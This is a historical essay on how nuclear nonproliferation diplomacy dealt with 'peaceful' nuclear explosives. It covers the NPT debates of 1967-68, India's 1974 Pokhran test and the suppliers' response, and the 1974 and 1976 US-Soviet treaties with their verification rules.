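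Several non-aligned governments accepted the American claim that peaceful nuclear explosives could not be told apart from weapons. Burma's delegate said that if that was so, there could be no disagreement about closing the loophole. García Robles reported that all the experts Mexico had consulted agreed that nobody could yet make the distinction. He had suggested an international programme to carry out explosions for countries that needed them, so that they would not squander scarce resources on making the explosives.

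Alva Myrdal of Sweden thought the facts supported a rule that applied to every country. Her proposal, in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Second Meeting* (1967), treated manufacture separately from use. The NPT would stop more countries from manufacturing nuclear explosives of any kind. A comprehensive test ban would then prohibit all nuclear explosions except those that an international body had licensed for peaceful purposes. The nuclear powers would keep the stocks of explosives, but they too would need a licence, even for excavation on their own territory.

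Myrdal's scheme would have spread the restrictions far more evenly than Foster's. But the licensing body would have had difficulty stopping a nuclear power from applying to dig a real canal and using the explosions to test a new design. Myrdal called for full international control but did not say how inspectors would examine a device whose design its owner kept secret.

### Brazil's reply

Myrdal said that, as far as she could see, nobody had argued that countries needed to make the explosives themselves. Before the meeting ended, Antonio Azeredo da Silveira of Brazil said that his country should be free to carry out peaceful explosions by its own means, under appropriate international control. His full argument, given on 4 July, takes up nearly all of the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Tenth Meeting* (1967).

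Foster had asked countries to renounce "one technology, without denying themselves the benefits of that technology". Azeredo da Silveira began by replying that this was a great deal to ask, because one technology leads to others. He said that a country such as Brazil, by giving up nuclear explosives, would also give up scientific advances with uses across industry and accept permanent inferiority and dependence. As evidence that the explosives had a future, he pointed to the American companies that were joining the government in Plowshare.

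That was reasonable evidence in July 1967. The first gas experiment was five months away, and later that year Brazil quoted a nuclear expert at a Las Vegas company who thought the United States alone would need about 1,000 peaceful explosions. Plowshare never led to a commercial project. The claim about wider benefits was doubtful even then. Poland's delegate pointed out that Sweden, Canada, India and Czechoslovakia had made progress with reactors without making a weapon, and Chalfont thought the civilian by-products of weapons work were very small.

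Azeredo da Silveira next argued that the similarity between peaceful and military technologies did not justify a ban. If the two are alike, he said, prohibiting one will not prevent a determined country from perfecting its knowledge for the other. He thought that limiting research in one branch of knowledge was unacceptable and, in the long run, unfeasible. Earlier that year he had told the non-aligned group that nobody could make people unlearn what they already knew.

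He was right that a treaty cannot remove knowledge. But the same objection would apply to a ban on nuclear weapons, which Brazil said it supported. A ban limits how far a government can go in the open. Where peaceful explosives are lawful, a country can design, build and fire them without breaking any rule until it arms one for war, and by then it has done nearly everything that matters. A ban on them puts the country in breach as soon as it makes the first one. Chalfont had claimed no more than this in February, when he read out a leading article from *The Times*. *The Times* conceded that the treaty could not stop anyone from reaching the threshold of nuclear power, but said that it could make a country pause there.

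Brazil's third argument was that the American plan would make its development depend on the goodwill of the nuclear powers. Azeredo da Silveira said that a nation's political will is never stable, and that what was true in 1939, 1945, 1956 or 1962 was no longer true in 1967. This was a serious objection to relying on a service that did not yet exist, but it also gave Argentina a good reason not to rely on Brazil's peaceful intentions.

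Finally, he said Brazil could give up nuclear explosives only if every other nation did so at the same time, for peaceful purposes as well as for weapons. A single international organisation would then make whatever explosives the world needed, and no state would keep the legal right or the material ability to produce them. He asked, rhetorically, whether the nuclear powers would find that agreeable. The rule he described disregarded purpose more completely than anything the Americans had proposed. On this point, Brazil objected mainly to applying such a rule to only some countries.

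Because no one was going to accept universal renunciation, Brazil proposed a rule based on purpose. States would promise not to use nuclear technology for weapons, and an international inspection system would verify that they kept the promise. Regional and global guarantees of peace would make it easier to keep. A country that developed peaceful explosives would not be violating the treaty, and Azeredo da Silveira expected the inspectors to establish objectively and unequivocally that the country had kept its promise.

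He did not explain what the inspectors would look at. They might confirm that a device had exploded in a particular hole, but they could not tell what the government would do with the next one or what its designers had learned from the last. In November Azeredo da Silveira told the non-aligned group that the technology could no longer stay hidden from scientists in developing countries, so governments should regulate it. Castañeda replied that no system of controls, however elaborate, could prevent the misuse of a canister that was in effect a bomb. Both may have been right, since the spread of knowledge makes a ban harder to enforce without making it easier to regulate by purpose.

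### India and the charge of discrimination

India shared Brazil's view of peaceful explosives but cared more about existing arsenals. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, some Indians began to call publicly for a bomb. According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, a history from an Indian defence institute, the delegation in Geneva then began asking for cuts to the nuclear powers' arsenals and for security for states without nuclear weapons. By 1967 India had a nuclear-armed neighbour that was not on the committee and did not intend to sign the treaty.

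In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that covered peaceful explosives as well as weapons. The committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) contains Trivedi's reply of 28 September. He said that the earlier drafts had at least been limited to weapons, but that the new ones would deny peaceful technology to most of the world and give the nuclear powers a "super-commercial monopoly" in explosions. He wanted every reference to peaceful explosive devices deleted.

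India was willing to accept controls if they applied to everyone. Trivedi proposed international safeguards to ensure that no country made or stockpiled nuclear weapons while developing peaceful explosives. Inspectors would concentrate on fissile material suitable for weapons and the plants that make it, including those in the nuclear-weapon states, since mines and reactors are not a military danger by themselves. He said that any suspicion should fall more on the powerful and armed than on the weak and unarmed.

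Such a system could have revealed a lot about how much fissile material each country was making, but it could not have distinguished peaceful explosives from weapons, as India needed it to. Both contain the same material, so inspectors would have had to let some of it leave the plant for use in peaceful explosives. After that, their records could not have shown whether it was intended for digging a canal or for a weapon, and García Robles's country with a hundred devices could have passed every inspection.

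Trivedi's complaint about fairness was stronger. The draft would bar states without nuclear weapons from making a single explosive and let the others make as many as they liked. In June, according to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he had protested that people misunderstood the non-aligned countries, which wanted nothing in return for giving up the bomb but thought that a treaty that let existing arsenals grow would fail to stop weapons from spreading. He added that it was illogical to assume a country wanted weapons because it rejected a discriminatory treaty, and that India had kept to its policy even after China exploded a thermonuclear device.

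He was right that India's objection did not prove it wanted a bomb. But the American case did not depend on India's intentions, since Fisher's main point was about what a country could do once it had built the device.

### What the treaty says

Articles I and II did not change after August 1967. In the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968), the British minister Fred Mulley welcomed their stability and the improvements elsewhere in the January 1968 draft. One of these improvements moved the promise of peaceful explosions from the preamble, which creates no duties of its own, into the body of the treaty as Article V.

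Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. It also bars them from assisting, encouraging or inducing a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire such weapons or devices. The word "control" makes the American service possible, because a nuclear-weapon state can take an explosive to a customer's site and set it off there as long as the customer never gets the power to do so itself.

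Trivedi had found a gap in the second part, which prohibits helping a state without nuclear weapons to manufacture them but does not prohibit one nuclear-weapon state from helping another to do so. He supposed this was an oversight that the drafters could easily correct, but they did not correct it.

Article II of the NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from receiving nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, from anyone. It also bars these states from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring such devices, and from seeking or receiving help in manufacturing them. The phrase "or other nuclear explosive devices" appears in all three duties, and it spared the drafters from having to distinguish a weapon from a peaceful explosive, a problem Latin American negotiators had spent two years on. The NPT defines neither, and for states without nuclear weapons it doesn't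 need to, because it forbids both.

The safeguards in Article III also treat all nuclear explosives alike. They are meant to detect nuclear energy being diverted from peaceful uses to weapons or other explosive devices, so putting material into an explosive for digging a canal counts as diversion, just as putting it into a bomb does. Inspectors have to find out whether material has gone into an explosive, not what the explosive is for. The definition of a nuclear-weapon state does not depend on purpose either. It covers any state that had made and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967, so no state could join the group later by any kind of explosion.

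Article V turns Foster's principles into law but leaves some details unsettled. Every party must take appropriate measures to make the potential benefits of peaceful explosions available, without discrimination, to members that have no nuclear weapons, under international observation and through international procedures. The charge for the devices must be as low as possible and exclude research and development. These members can obtain the benefits under one or more special agreements, through an international body in which states without nuclear weapons are adequately represented. Negotiations on the agreements must start as soon as possible after the treaty enters into force. Members can also obtain the benefits through a bilateral arrangement with a supplier.

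Much of this was a promise to make arrangements later. The article names no body and sets no deadline for finishing the negotiations. It refers to "potential" benefits, so if peaceful explosions turned out to be useless, a nuclear-weapon state would have to provide very little. Mexico had asked for stronger duties, but Mulley said Britain could not have fulfilled them in the foreseeable future, and he thought it unlikely that Britain would ever develop the technology. In practice the promise depended on the United States and the Soviet Union.

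Under the NPT's own terms, the two groups of states stood as follows.

| Activity | State without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon state |
|---|---|---|
| Making a nuclear explosive for its armed forces | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Making one to dig a canal or free natural gas | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Peaceful explosion on its own territory | Only if a nuclear-weapon state carries it out and keeps control of the device | Allowed |
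| Giving another state a device or control of one | Does not arise | Forbidden |

The first two rows of the table are identical because whether a state may build a device depends on which state it is, not on the device's purpose. The American argument was that a peaceful explosive can be used as a weapon, so a ban on one needs to cover the other. That is a reason to treat the two kinds of device alike, but it does not justify treating states differently, since a device in American hands could destroy a city as easily as one in Brazilian hands.

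Supporters of the treaty had two other reasons for that. One was that a first nuclear device gives a country a new ability, while one more adds little for a country with thousands, so a ban on newcomers prevents the larger change. The other was that the nuclear powers would not give up their weapons in 1968, and many governments preferred an unequal treaty to none. Mulley said it would be logically absurd to inspect whether nuclear-weapon states were diverting material to weapons that the treaty allowed them to make, though Britain offered to accept some safeguards anyway. Trivedi answered that if it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to stop, it was just as unrealistic to expect enthusiasm from countries living under the threat of their weapons.

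Neither reason shows that the nuclear powers had to be free to carry out peaceful explosions at home without permission. Myrdal's licences would have limited that freedom and still kept nuclear explosives from countries that did not have them. The United States and the Soviet Union had little reason to accept licences in 1968. They also had little need to disguise weapon tests as engineering, because the 1963 treaty let them test weapons underground. What they themselves might learn from a peaceful explosion would matter only when they began to limit underground weapon tests.

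The NPT entered into force in March 1970. Brazil and India had not signed it, so Article II did not bind them.

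## India's test of 1974

At 8:05 on the morning of 18 May 1974, Indian scientists exploded a nuclear device about 100 metres beneath the Thar Desert, near Pokhran in Rajasthan. Two hours later the Indian foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told Schneider, the diplomat in charge of the American embassy that day. According to Schneider's report, *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Singh said the experiment was meant to keep India up to date with a technology useful for mining and earth moving, and that India remained absolutely committed against military uses of nuclear energy. Schneider replied that the United States did not believe anyone could tell peaceful explosions from military ones. The two governments had already stated these positions to each other in a dispute over what India had promised when it accepted foreign help with a reactor.

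### The device and its plutonium

The device worked by implosion, like the Nagasaki bomb. High explosive crushed a core of plutonium until it became supercritical. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* describes the device as simpler in design than the American one and not a deliverable weapon. According to the Nuclear Museum, the device weighed 3,000 pounds, less than a third of the Nagasaki bomb's weight, so it was light enough for an aircraft to carry.

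The plutonium came from CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor near Bombay that Canada supplied under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. According to the catalogue entry for the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and trained Indian staff, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. A reactor of this type can run on natural uranium if heavy water slows its neutrons, and the United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water. Running the reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and from 1964 India had its own plant for separating plutonium from the used fuel. India had a civilian reason to build the plant, because it planned to use plutonium in breeder reactors that would turn its plentiful thorium into fuel. Before the test, American analysts estimated that India had 50 to 60 kilograms of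 plutonium, several times what one device needs.

India announced a yield of 12 kilotons. According to the Atomic Archive, about 8 is more likely, and a secret American assessment from 1996 called the test a "near failure". Jha reports in *'Smiling Buddha' was a near failure, claims US cable* that the assessment gave no reason, though the phrase may refer to a very low yield. Outsiders had to estimate the yield from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the rock as well as the explosion. The yield affects how good a weapon the design would have made, but it does not show what the explosion was for, since American and Soviet engineers had used both smaller and larger charges for civilian work.

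In January 1975 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the project, and a colleague presented a paper with their measurements at a meeting of the IAEA. The ground had risen in a dome 170 metres across and 34 metres high, then fallen back to leave a crater 94 metres across and only 10 metres deep. A civil engineer would want to know these details of how the ground behaved. They also said that no radioactivity had escaped, which nobody outside India could check.

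The test was also cheap, which undercut Fisher's 1966 argument that a newcomer's spending would reveal its purpose. India already had the reactor, the separation plant and the physicists, and an American report of June 1974 put the cost of the explosion at about $10 million. Observers could not infer the government's intentions from so small a sum, spent in a programme whose equipment served both civilian and military ends.

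### What "peaceful" meant in the contracts

No treaty that India had joined forbade the test. India was outside the NPT, and the 1963 test ban, which it had signed, allowed underground explosions. Any legal objection therefore had to rest on the agreements under which Canada and the United States had helped with CIRUS.

In the Indian magazine *Frontline*, the political scientist Itty Abraham and the physicist M. V. Ramana quote the Canadian agreement of April 1956, which obliged India to ensure that the reactor and any products of its use would be "employed for peaceful purposes only". Plutonium is plainly such a product. The American heavy-water contract, which American documents date to March of either 1956 or 1960, was less clear. Its main clause, which the State Department (1970) quoted in a cable to its embassy in New Delhi, limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic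 energy for peaceful purposes". Heavy water slows neutrons but does not become part of the plutonium. So while Canada had to argue only that an explosive could not be peaceful, the United States also had to argue that India's promise covered the plutonium.

Neither contract defined "peaceful" or gave anyone the right to inspect CIRUS. In April 1956 there was little reason to think about peaceful explosions, since Livermore did not propose its conference on them until that November.

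The suppliers could argue that nobody in 1956 had thought of a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use of a research reactor, and that no donor would knowingly have given away the means to make one. India could answer that the United States had since run Plowshare, and that the NPT itself referred to peaceful explosions. It was hard to see why "peaceful" should cover an explosion in New Mexico but not one in Rajasthan.

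India could also point to its 1963 agreement with the United States on two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. A legal annex to a 1972 briefing by Joseph Sisco, the State Department official responsible for South Asia, summarises the agreement (in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*). India had promised to use American fuel and equipment "solely for peaceful purposes" and not for any "military purpose". This suggests that "peaceful" meant non-military rather than non-explosive. The American government nevertheless read the agreement as prohibiting research on any nuclear explosive.

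India's reading was defensible on the wording alone. It is weaker given why the suppliers wanted the clause, since a government worried that its reactor might contribute to a bomb would have had the same worry about a device that could serve as one.

### The warnings

Well before the test, Canada and the United States both told India how they understood the promise. In about 1970, Canadian officials noticed that India had stopped releasing figures on plutonium production. After that, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau and then other Canadian officials warned India directly that Canadian plutonium should not go into any kind of nuclear device. Declassified cables in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describe these warnings.

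In an October cable, *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), State Department officials worried that India might use the plutonium according to its own reading of the contracts and then blame Washington for keeping silent. So on 16 November American officials gave the Indian Atomic Energy Commission a formal note in Bombay. It repeated Fisher's technical argument and concluded that developing peaceful explosives was "tantamount to the development of nuclear weapons". The United States would therefore not accept any explosive use of CIRUS plutonium as peaceful.

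According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, an account of declassified documents, Indian officials answered that India did not intend to make weapons but was free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose.

The American note was stronger on physics than on law. In it, the United States argued that any other position would be inconsistent with its duties under the NPT and the Atomic Energy Act. But India had not joined the NPT, and a treaty between other countries could not change what India had already promised. The lawyers advising Sisco accepted the same principle when they wrote that the NPT could not alter American obligations to India under the contracts. The Atomic Energy Act was also an awkward authority to cite, because it defines a nuclear weapon by its "principal purpose".

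Even so, after the exchange India could not plead ignorance, and the United States could not say that India had deceived it. On the day of the test, Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, reviewed India's past statements and found "no dissimulation" in them. Indian officials had said openly that they were studying peaceful explosives, but not what they would do next.

The State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, a 1972 study for the White House, had predicted that India would "undoubtedly" call any test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It also suggested offering to carry out peaceful explosions for India, a service the NPT envisaged for its members. Sisco thought the idea unpromising because India was very unlikely to accept.

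The threat behind the warnings was weak. The lawyers thought that if India broke its promise, the only step under the atomic agreements likely to have much effect was to withhold enriched uranium from the Tarapur plant. That could eventually deprive India of up to 400 megawatts of electricity, but India might then refuse to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it had borrowed to build the plant.

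American intelligence nevertheless did not foresee the test. An estimate of August 1972 put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". The official post-mortem blamed the low priority that policymakers gave the subject, and found that analysts had requested satellite photographs but never asked anyone to examine some of them. State Department analysts had warned that India might succeed in hiding its preparations. After the test, nobody doubted that India had set off a nuclear explosion, and people argued only about its purpose.

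### Research or a bomb

India's claim to a civilian purpose predated the test by nearly a decade. In November 1964 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri told parliament that Homi Bhabha, the founder of the atomic programme, had persuaded him that nuclear devices would be useful for building big tunnels and removing mountains. But China had carried out its first nuclear test six weeks earlier, and Shastri was under pressure to respond with a bomb. Abraham and Ramana think the peaceful label let the atomic establishment disguise its move into weapons design.

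Ramanna defended the official account in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Raja Ramanna* (1987). He said that the superpowers had praised nuclear explosions as a way to recover oil and even divert rivers, and that papers calling them impossible and uneconomic appeared only after India had tried one. This was an exaggeration, since in 1970 an American presidential commission had advised against relying on nuclear digging. But the last Plowshare explosion took place only a year and a day before Pokhran, and the Soviet programme continued for many years afterwards. An Indian engineer in 1972 could reasonably have thought the technology worth investigating.

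The best evidence in India's favour is that it did not go on to build an arsenal. According to the National Security Archive, the government did not make a basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. In August 1974 American analysts had wrongly thought it likely that India would start a covert programme to produce a few. Ramanna cited the absence of further tests as proof of India's restraint. He also said a weapon requires accurate delivery and miniaturisation, which he considered harder than the nuclear part.

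But the absence of further tests also counts against the research explanation. India could learn very little about its own oil from one explosion in a desert, since even the long Soviet programme left much to learn about what explosions did to oil fields. When members of parliament asked about this in August 1974, the petroleum minister said only that the state oil company was studying the published literature. A government seriously interested in recovering oil with nuclear explosives, or in building a varied arsenal, would have needed more tests. A single explosion fits best with a government that wanted to establish that it could make a nuclear explosive and had not decided what to do next.

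Some other evidence points towards military interest. Indira Gandhi, prime minister from 1966, had approved money for missile projects from 1970. In 1965 Bhabha and other Indian leaders had discussed with an American visitor the idea of laying nuclear mines along the Chinese border, which would have needed neither bombers nor missiles. The secrecy at Pokhran is harder to interpret. While army engineers dug the shaft, officials told nearby villagers that the government was looking for oil, and Ramanna told the engineers that they were preparing a seismic experiment. An ordinary civilian project would not need cover stories, but India had good reason to hide even a test with purely civilian aims from suppliers who had already objected.

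In October 1997 Ramanna told the Press Trust of India that "The Pokhran test was a bomb" and was "not all that peaceful" (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 2001). He went on to compare the explosion to a gun, which is a gun whether one shoots at a person or at the ground. Fisher had made a similar argument about the device. Ramanna was conceding that India had exploded something that could serve as a bomb, which Indian diplomats had always tried to avoid saying. Although his words are often read as a confession that the peaceful purpose was a lie, they do not show that the government planned to build an arsenal.

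P. K. Iyengar, Ramanna's deputy on the project, remembered the programme differently. In *Briefings on Nuclear Technology* (2009), he wrote that "India did not work for the bomb". Both men were speaking decades later and had reputations to protect, so neither statement settles the matter.

Documents are unlikely to settle it either. Abraham and Ramana describe a film in which Ramanna explains that the planners avoided putting decisions on paper to prevent leaks. Gandhi apparently gave a spoken order to build the device while touring the laboratory on 7 September 1972. George Perkovich, who wrote the history *India's Nuclear Bomb*, conjectures that the decision had support in principle by late 1971, that work on the components began in the spring of 1972, and that formal approval came that September. The dates do weaken a popular explanation that Gandhi exploded the device to distract Indians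 from a rail strike and rising prices. In September 1972 she was at the height of her power after India's victory over Pakistan.

Perkovich writes that the scientists persuaded the government to authorise the test, according to a review of his history in American Scientist. If so, the people who built the device and the prime minister who approved it may have wanted it for different reasons, as one would expect from Barletta's account of the coalitions behind peaceful explosives. What India "really" intended would then be less clear than either side supposed in 1974.

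### Canada, Pakistan and the suppliers

Canada reacted most strongly and stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage India from testing, but it did not criticise the test afterwards, and it replaced some of what Canada had withdrawn. One supplier's penalty had little effect if another supplier would make up the loss.

The American government expressed "disappointment" and did very little in public. Richard Nixon was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal, and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, had never cared much for the NPT. In June the group of governments that gave India economic aid pledged $1.4 billion, $200 million more than the year before. Some officials wanted a firmer response. In a memorandum on the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), one of them argued that India had apparently done exactly what the 1970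 note had warned against. The official added that other countries close to a bomb were watching, and that letting the matter pass would undermine the principle the United States was asking them to accept.

Kissinger gave Indian diplomats a different argument from the one in the note. He told them that an advanced country could precisely control the nature of a peaceful explosion, while a country at an early stage could not, so the same explosion had a different significance depending on which country carried it out. This was hard to reconcile with the claim that peaceful and military explosions were indistinguishable. It also gave no reassurance to India, which had rejected the NPT as discriminatory. The sounder reason for treating newcomers differently is that a first explosion gives a country a new ability, however precisely it controls the explosion.

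Pakistan did not believe that the test was peaceful. Gandhi wrote to its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, on 22 May to reassure him of India's peaceful intentions, according to a report from that week that Dawn has reprinted. In June Bhutto told the National Assembly that India was "brandishing the nuclear sword" to extract concessions. Chalfont had predicted this sort of reaction in 1967. Bhutto had already decided on a weapons programme in early 1972, after Pakistan lost the war with India, and the test gave him another reason to continue it.

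Elsewhere the label helped India. Yugoslavia accepted it and sent scientists to discuss cooperation, and the head of the French atomic energy commission sent a telegram of congratulation, which alarmed his own foreign ministry. Homi Sethna, the head of India's atomic programme, told the American ambassador that Egypt and Libya had asked India for the technology to make nuclear weapons, and that India had no intention of providing it. If Sethna's account was accurate, both governments understood that a country able to set off a peaceful explosion could also make nuclear weapons.

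The United States began consulting other exporters, which led to a meeting of seven supplier countries in London in 1975. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. As nuclear power spread, concern about the sale of plants that produce weapons material would have given the exporters reason to talk anyway, but the Indian test made the need urgent. Members did not have to join the NPT, so France, which had refused to sign it, could take part. This addressed the problem Canada had run into, because a buyer could no longer count so easily on finding another seller.

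The guidelines that the suppliers sent to the IAEA in January 1978 also required a buyer of listed nuclear goods to give a formal assurance excluding any use that would lead to a nuclear explosive device. If the 1956 agreement had contained such a clause, Canada would have had to prove only that its reactor had produced the plutonium, whatever India's purpose was. India saw the danger of such a clause and refused when France asked it to promise not to use French-supplied material in any future explosion. Ramanna called the suppliers' clubs "colonial". The US Congress also passed a law in 1978 that tightened American export rules.

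### What the test added

Officials had understood from the beginning that peaceful nuclear technology could be used to make weapons. An American government report of 1946 called the development of atomic energy for peace and for bombs largely "interchangeable and interdependent". In 1948 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, admitted to the assembly drafting its constitution that he did not know how to distinguish between the two. The Indian test was a vivid example of a known possibility, since a donated research reactor supplied the plutonium for an explosive. People often say that the test showed that peaceful and military nuclear technology could not be told apart. Congressional Digest's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*, for example, says it "demonstrated" that technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be used to produce nuclear weapons.

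The narrower claim about explosives was not new either, as Fisher had made it in August 1966. India's ambassador, Trivedi, had accepted in Geneva that a peaceful device and a weapon used the same technology, and had argued only that a weapon has features that a peaceful device lacks. The Pokhran test could not have proved the claim, because no outsider examined the device and the seismic waves carried no information about the explosion's purpose. The test therefore gave no new technical reason to stop believing that peaceful devices and weapons could be distinguished.

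After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful, diplomats had a real case to argue about instead of hypothetical ones. Nobody could refute India's claim, because it had no stock of warheads and the world's two largest nuclear powers had said for years that such explosions had civilian uses. Countries with reason to fear India still could not rely on the claim, because no tunnel, mine or oil well followed, and a weapons test could have looked exactly the same. American analysts with access to secret reporting concluded in August 1974 that India might not yet have decided whether to develop weapons, in which case it had no settled intention for even perfect intelligence to discover.

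Inspectors at CIRUS could have noticed plutonium leaving the fuel cycle and given the suppliers time to object before the explosion. But as long as India held that a peaceful explosive was a peaceful use, finding the plutonium would only have started the same argument earlier. A contract that ruled out any explosive device would have helped more, because it would have left much less to argue about. The failure at Pokhran was therefore partly due to poor drafting. It shows that a purpose-based promise works badly when the parties have not agreed on what the purpose includes. It is weaker evidence against a promise that spells this out and lets inspectors check it.

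Even under a clearer definition of "peaceful", however, India would have kept what it gained from the test. After 18 May it had a design that worked, though with a disappointing yield, and a team that had designed, built and detonated a device. On the day of the test, State Department analysts noted that two large reactors under construction in India, both outside international safeguards, could eventually produce enough plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons. Gandhi said that month that India was "a nuclear country, not a nuclear weapons country". She may have been sincere, but when a later Indian government announced new tests in 1998, it spoke openly of a "weaponised nuclear programme".

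## Attempts to permit explosions under rules, 1974 to 1990

On 3 July 1974, less than seven weeks after India's test, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It limits the two countries' underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union wanted to continue using nuclear explosives in its economy, so the two governments had to find a way to keep civilian explosions lawful without undermining the limit on weapon tests.

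### Why the weapon limit needed a second treaty

In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Roland Timerbaev, who represented the Soviet foreign ministry in the negotiations, recalls that Soviet weapons officials first wanted a graded quota, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The Americans would not discuss numbers, and the delegations finished the text in about three weeks, leaving the limit blank for the leaders to fill in. A former deputy of Henry Kissinger later told Timerbaev that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister had agreed on 200, and Nixon had then held out for 150. That limit matched no physical threshold, but both countries could accept it because they had largely finished developing their biggest warheads.

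Article III of the treaty excludes peaceful explosions and promises a separate agreement on them. Until that agreement existed, the limit had a loophole. A government that wanted to test a 400-kiloton warhead could drill a shaft away from its test site, announce that it was making a cavern for gas storage, and fire the warhead there. A looser limit for civilian explosions would only have narrowed the loophole, since a civilian limit of 300 kilotons would still have allowed a 300-kiloton warhead test under a civilian label. A White House briefing on the finished agreement explained that with the same limit on both kinds of explosion, neither country had any incentive to pass off a weapon test as a peaceful one.

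The Soviet Union wanted civilian explosions above 150 kilotons. The negotiators tried hard to find a way to allow them without providing the weapon benefits that the 1974 treaty ruled out. They did not find one, according to the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a briefing for American allies. The treaty they negotiated therefore leaves larger explosions for the parties to consider later. This was a loss to anyone hoping to dig cheaply, because the largest explosives were expected to cost by far the least per ton.

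These negotiations took 18 months. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed the result, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, on 28 May 1976.

The drafters also used location to decide which treaty governed an explosion. Any underground nuclear explosion at a declared weapon test site counts as a weapon test, even if its only purpose is to crack rock for a gas company. Any explosion elsewhere counts as peaceful and has to follow the 1976 treaty. Timerbaev calls this rule a formality, which the two sides adopted because they had found it practically impossible to tell weapon tests from peaceful explosions. He concedes that a government could still disguise one as the other.

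### What the 1976 treaty allows

A single peaceful explosion may not exceed 150 kilotons. Excavation was harder to regulate because it takes a row of charges fired almost together. Distant seismometers record only the combined shock, so a total of 300 kilotons could come from two charges of 150, or from one of 290 and one of 10. The treaty counts charges as a group if successive explosions are no more than five seconds apart and all the charges can be connected by straight lines between them, each no longer than 40 kilometres. A group may total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if it exceeds 150, the other country must be able to identify and measure every charge in it.

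The treaty also restricts explosions by purpose. It forbids any that does not carry out a "peaceful application", and an agreed statement excludes the testing of new explosives from that term. According to the State Department's *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1976), a designer who wanted to test a cleaner charge for digging canals had to do so at a weapon test site, where the explosion counted as a weapon test.

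The original protocol required more information and more access as the planned total yield rose. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, includes the protocol and both treaties.

| Planned total yield | Information due before the explosion | Foreign observers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 kilotons | Purpose, place, date, total yield, type of rock, relevant features of the project | None |
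| Over 50 | Also the number of charges and the yield, depth and position of each | None |
| Over 75 | Also a detailed account of the geology | None |
| Over 100 | Also a large-scale map and a list of the site's facilities | Only if both governments agreed |
| Over 150 | The same | By right, with equipment to measure each charge |
| Over 500 | The same | By right, with a network of seismometers as well |

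To measure a charge's yield, the observers had a sensing cable lowered into the same hole. The shock wave from the explosion short-circuits the cable as it travels up the hole, and the changing electrical signal shows how fast the wave is moving. Its speed close to the charge gives a more accurate estimate of the yield than seismic waves that have crossed a continent.

Each government worried that the other would use the equipment for spying, so visitors who brought their own had to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The hosts picked one set for use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion. The hosts' staff also took all the photographs, using the visitors' instant cameras, and each side got a copy.

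### A canal under the rules

The Soviet plan for a canal from the Pechora river once called for as many as 250 nuclear charges, fired in salvos of up to 20, according to the US State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* of early 1977. A hypothetical salvo for one stretch might have used 20 charges of 60 kilotons each, placed 150 metres apart.

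Each of the 20 charges yields 60 kilotons, well under the 150-kiloton limit, and their total of 1,200 kilotons is under the group limit. Because that total exceeds 500 kilotons, the protocol allows no more than five charges of 50 kilotons or less in the row, and this row has none. With 80-kiloton charges, the total of 1,600 kilotons would exceed the group limit, so the engineers would have to split the row into two groups and fire them more than five seconds apart.

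The protocol also sets a minimum depth of 30 × Y^(1/3.4) metres, where Y is the yield in kilotons. For 60 kilotons, this is 100 metres.

The delay between charges is limited because the shock wave from one could wreck the cable beside the next before that cable has finished taking its measurements. Under the rule, the longest permitted delay in milliseconds is the distance from a charge to its neighbour's cable minus ten times the cube root of the yield, all divided by six. With the cable about 150 metres away, that is (150 − 39) ÷ 6, or about 18 milliseconds.

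The Soviet government would have had to announce the project and its purpose at least 180 days before lowering the first charge. Up to 30 American observers could have arrived 20 days before the lowering began and set up as many as 25 seismic stations around the site to detect any hidden extra charge. They could have examined rock from the holes, watched each charge go down and confirmed its depth. They could also have moved along agreed routes within ten kilometres of the charges to check that the surroundings fitted a canal project.

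A project that met all these conditions could still have been illegal. The 1976 treaty keeps the 1963 ban on explosions whose debris crosses a border, and the United States maintained that any major excavation would violate that ban.

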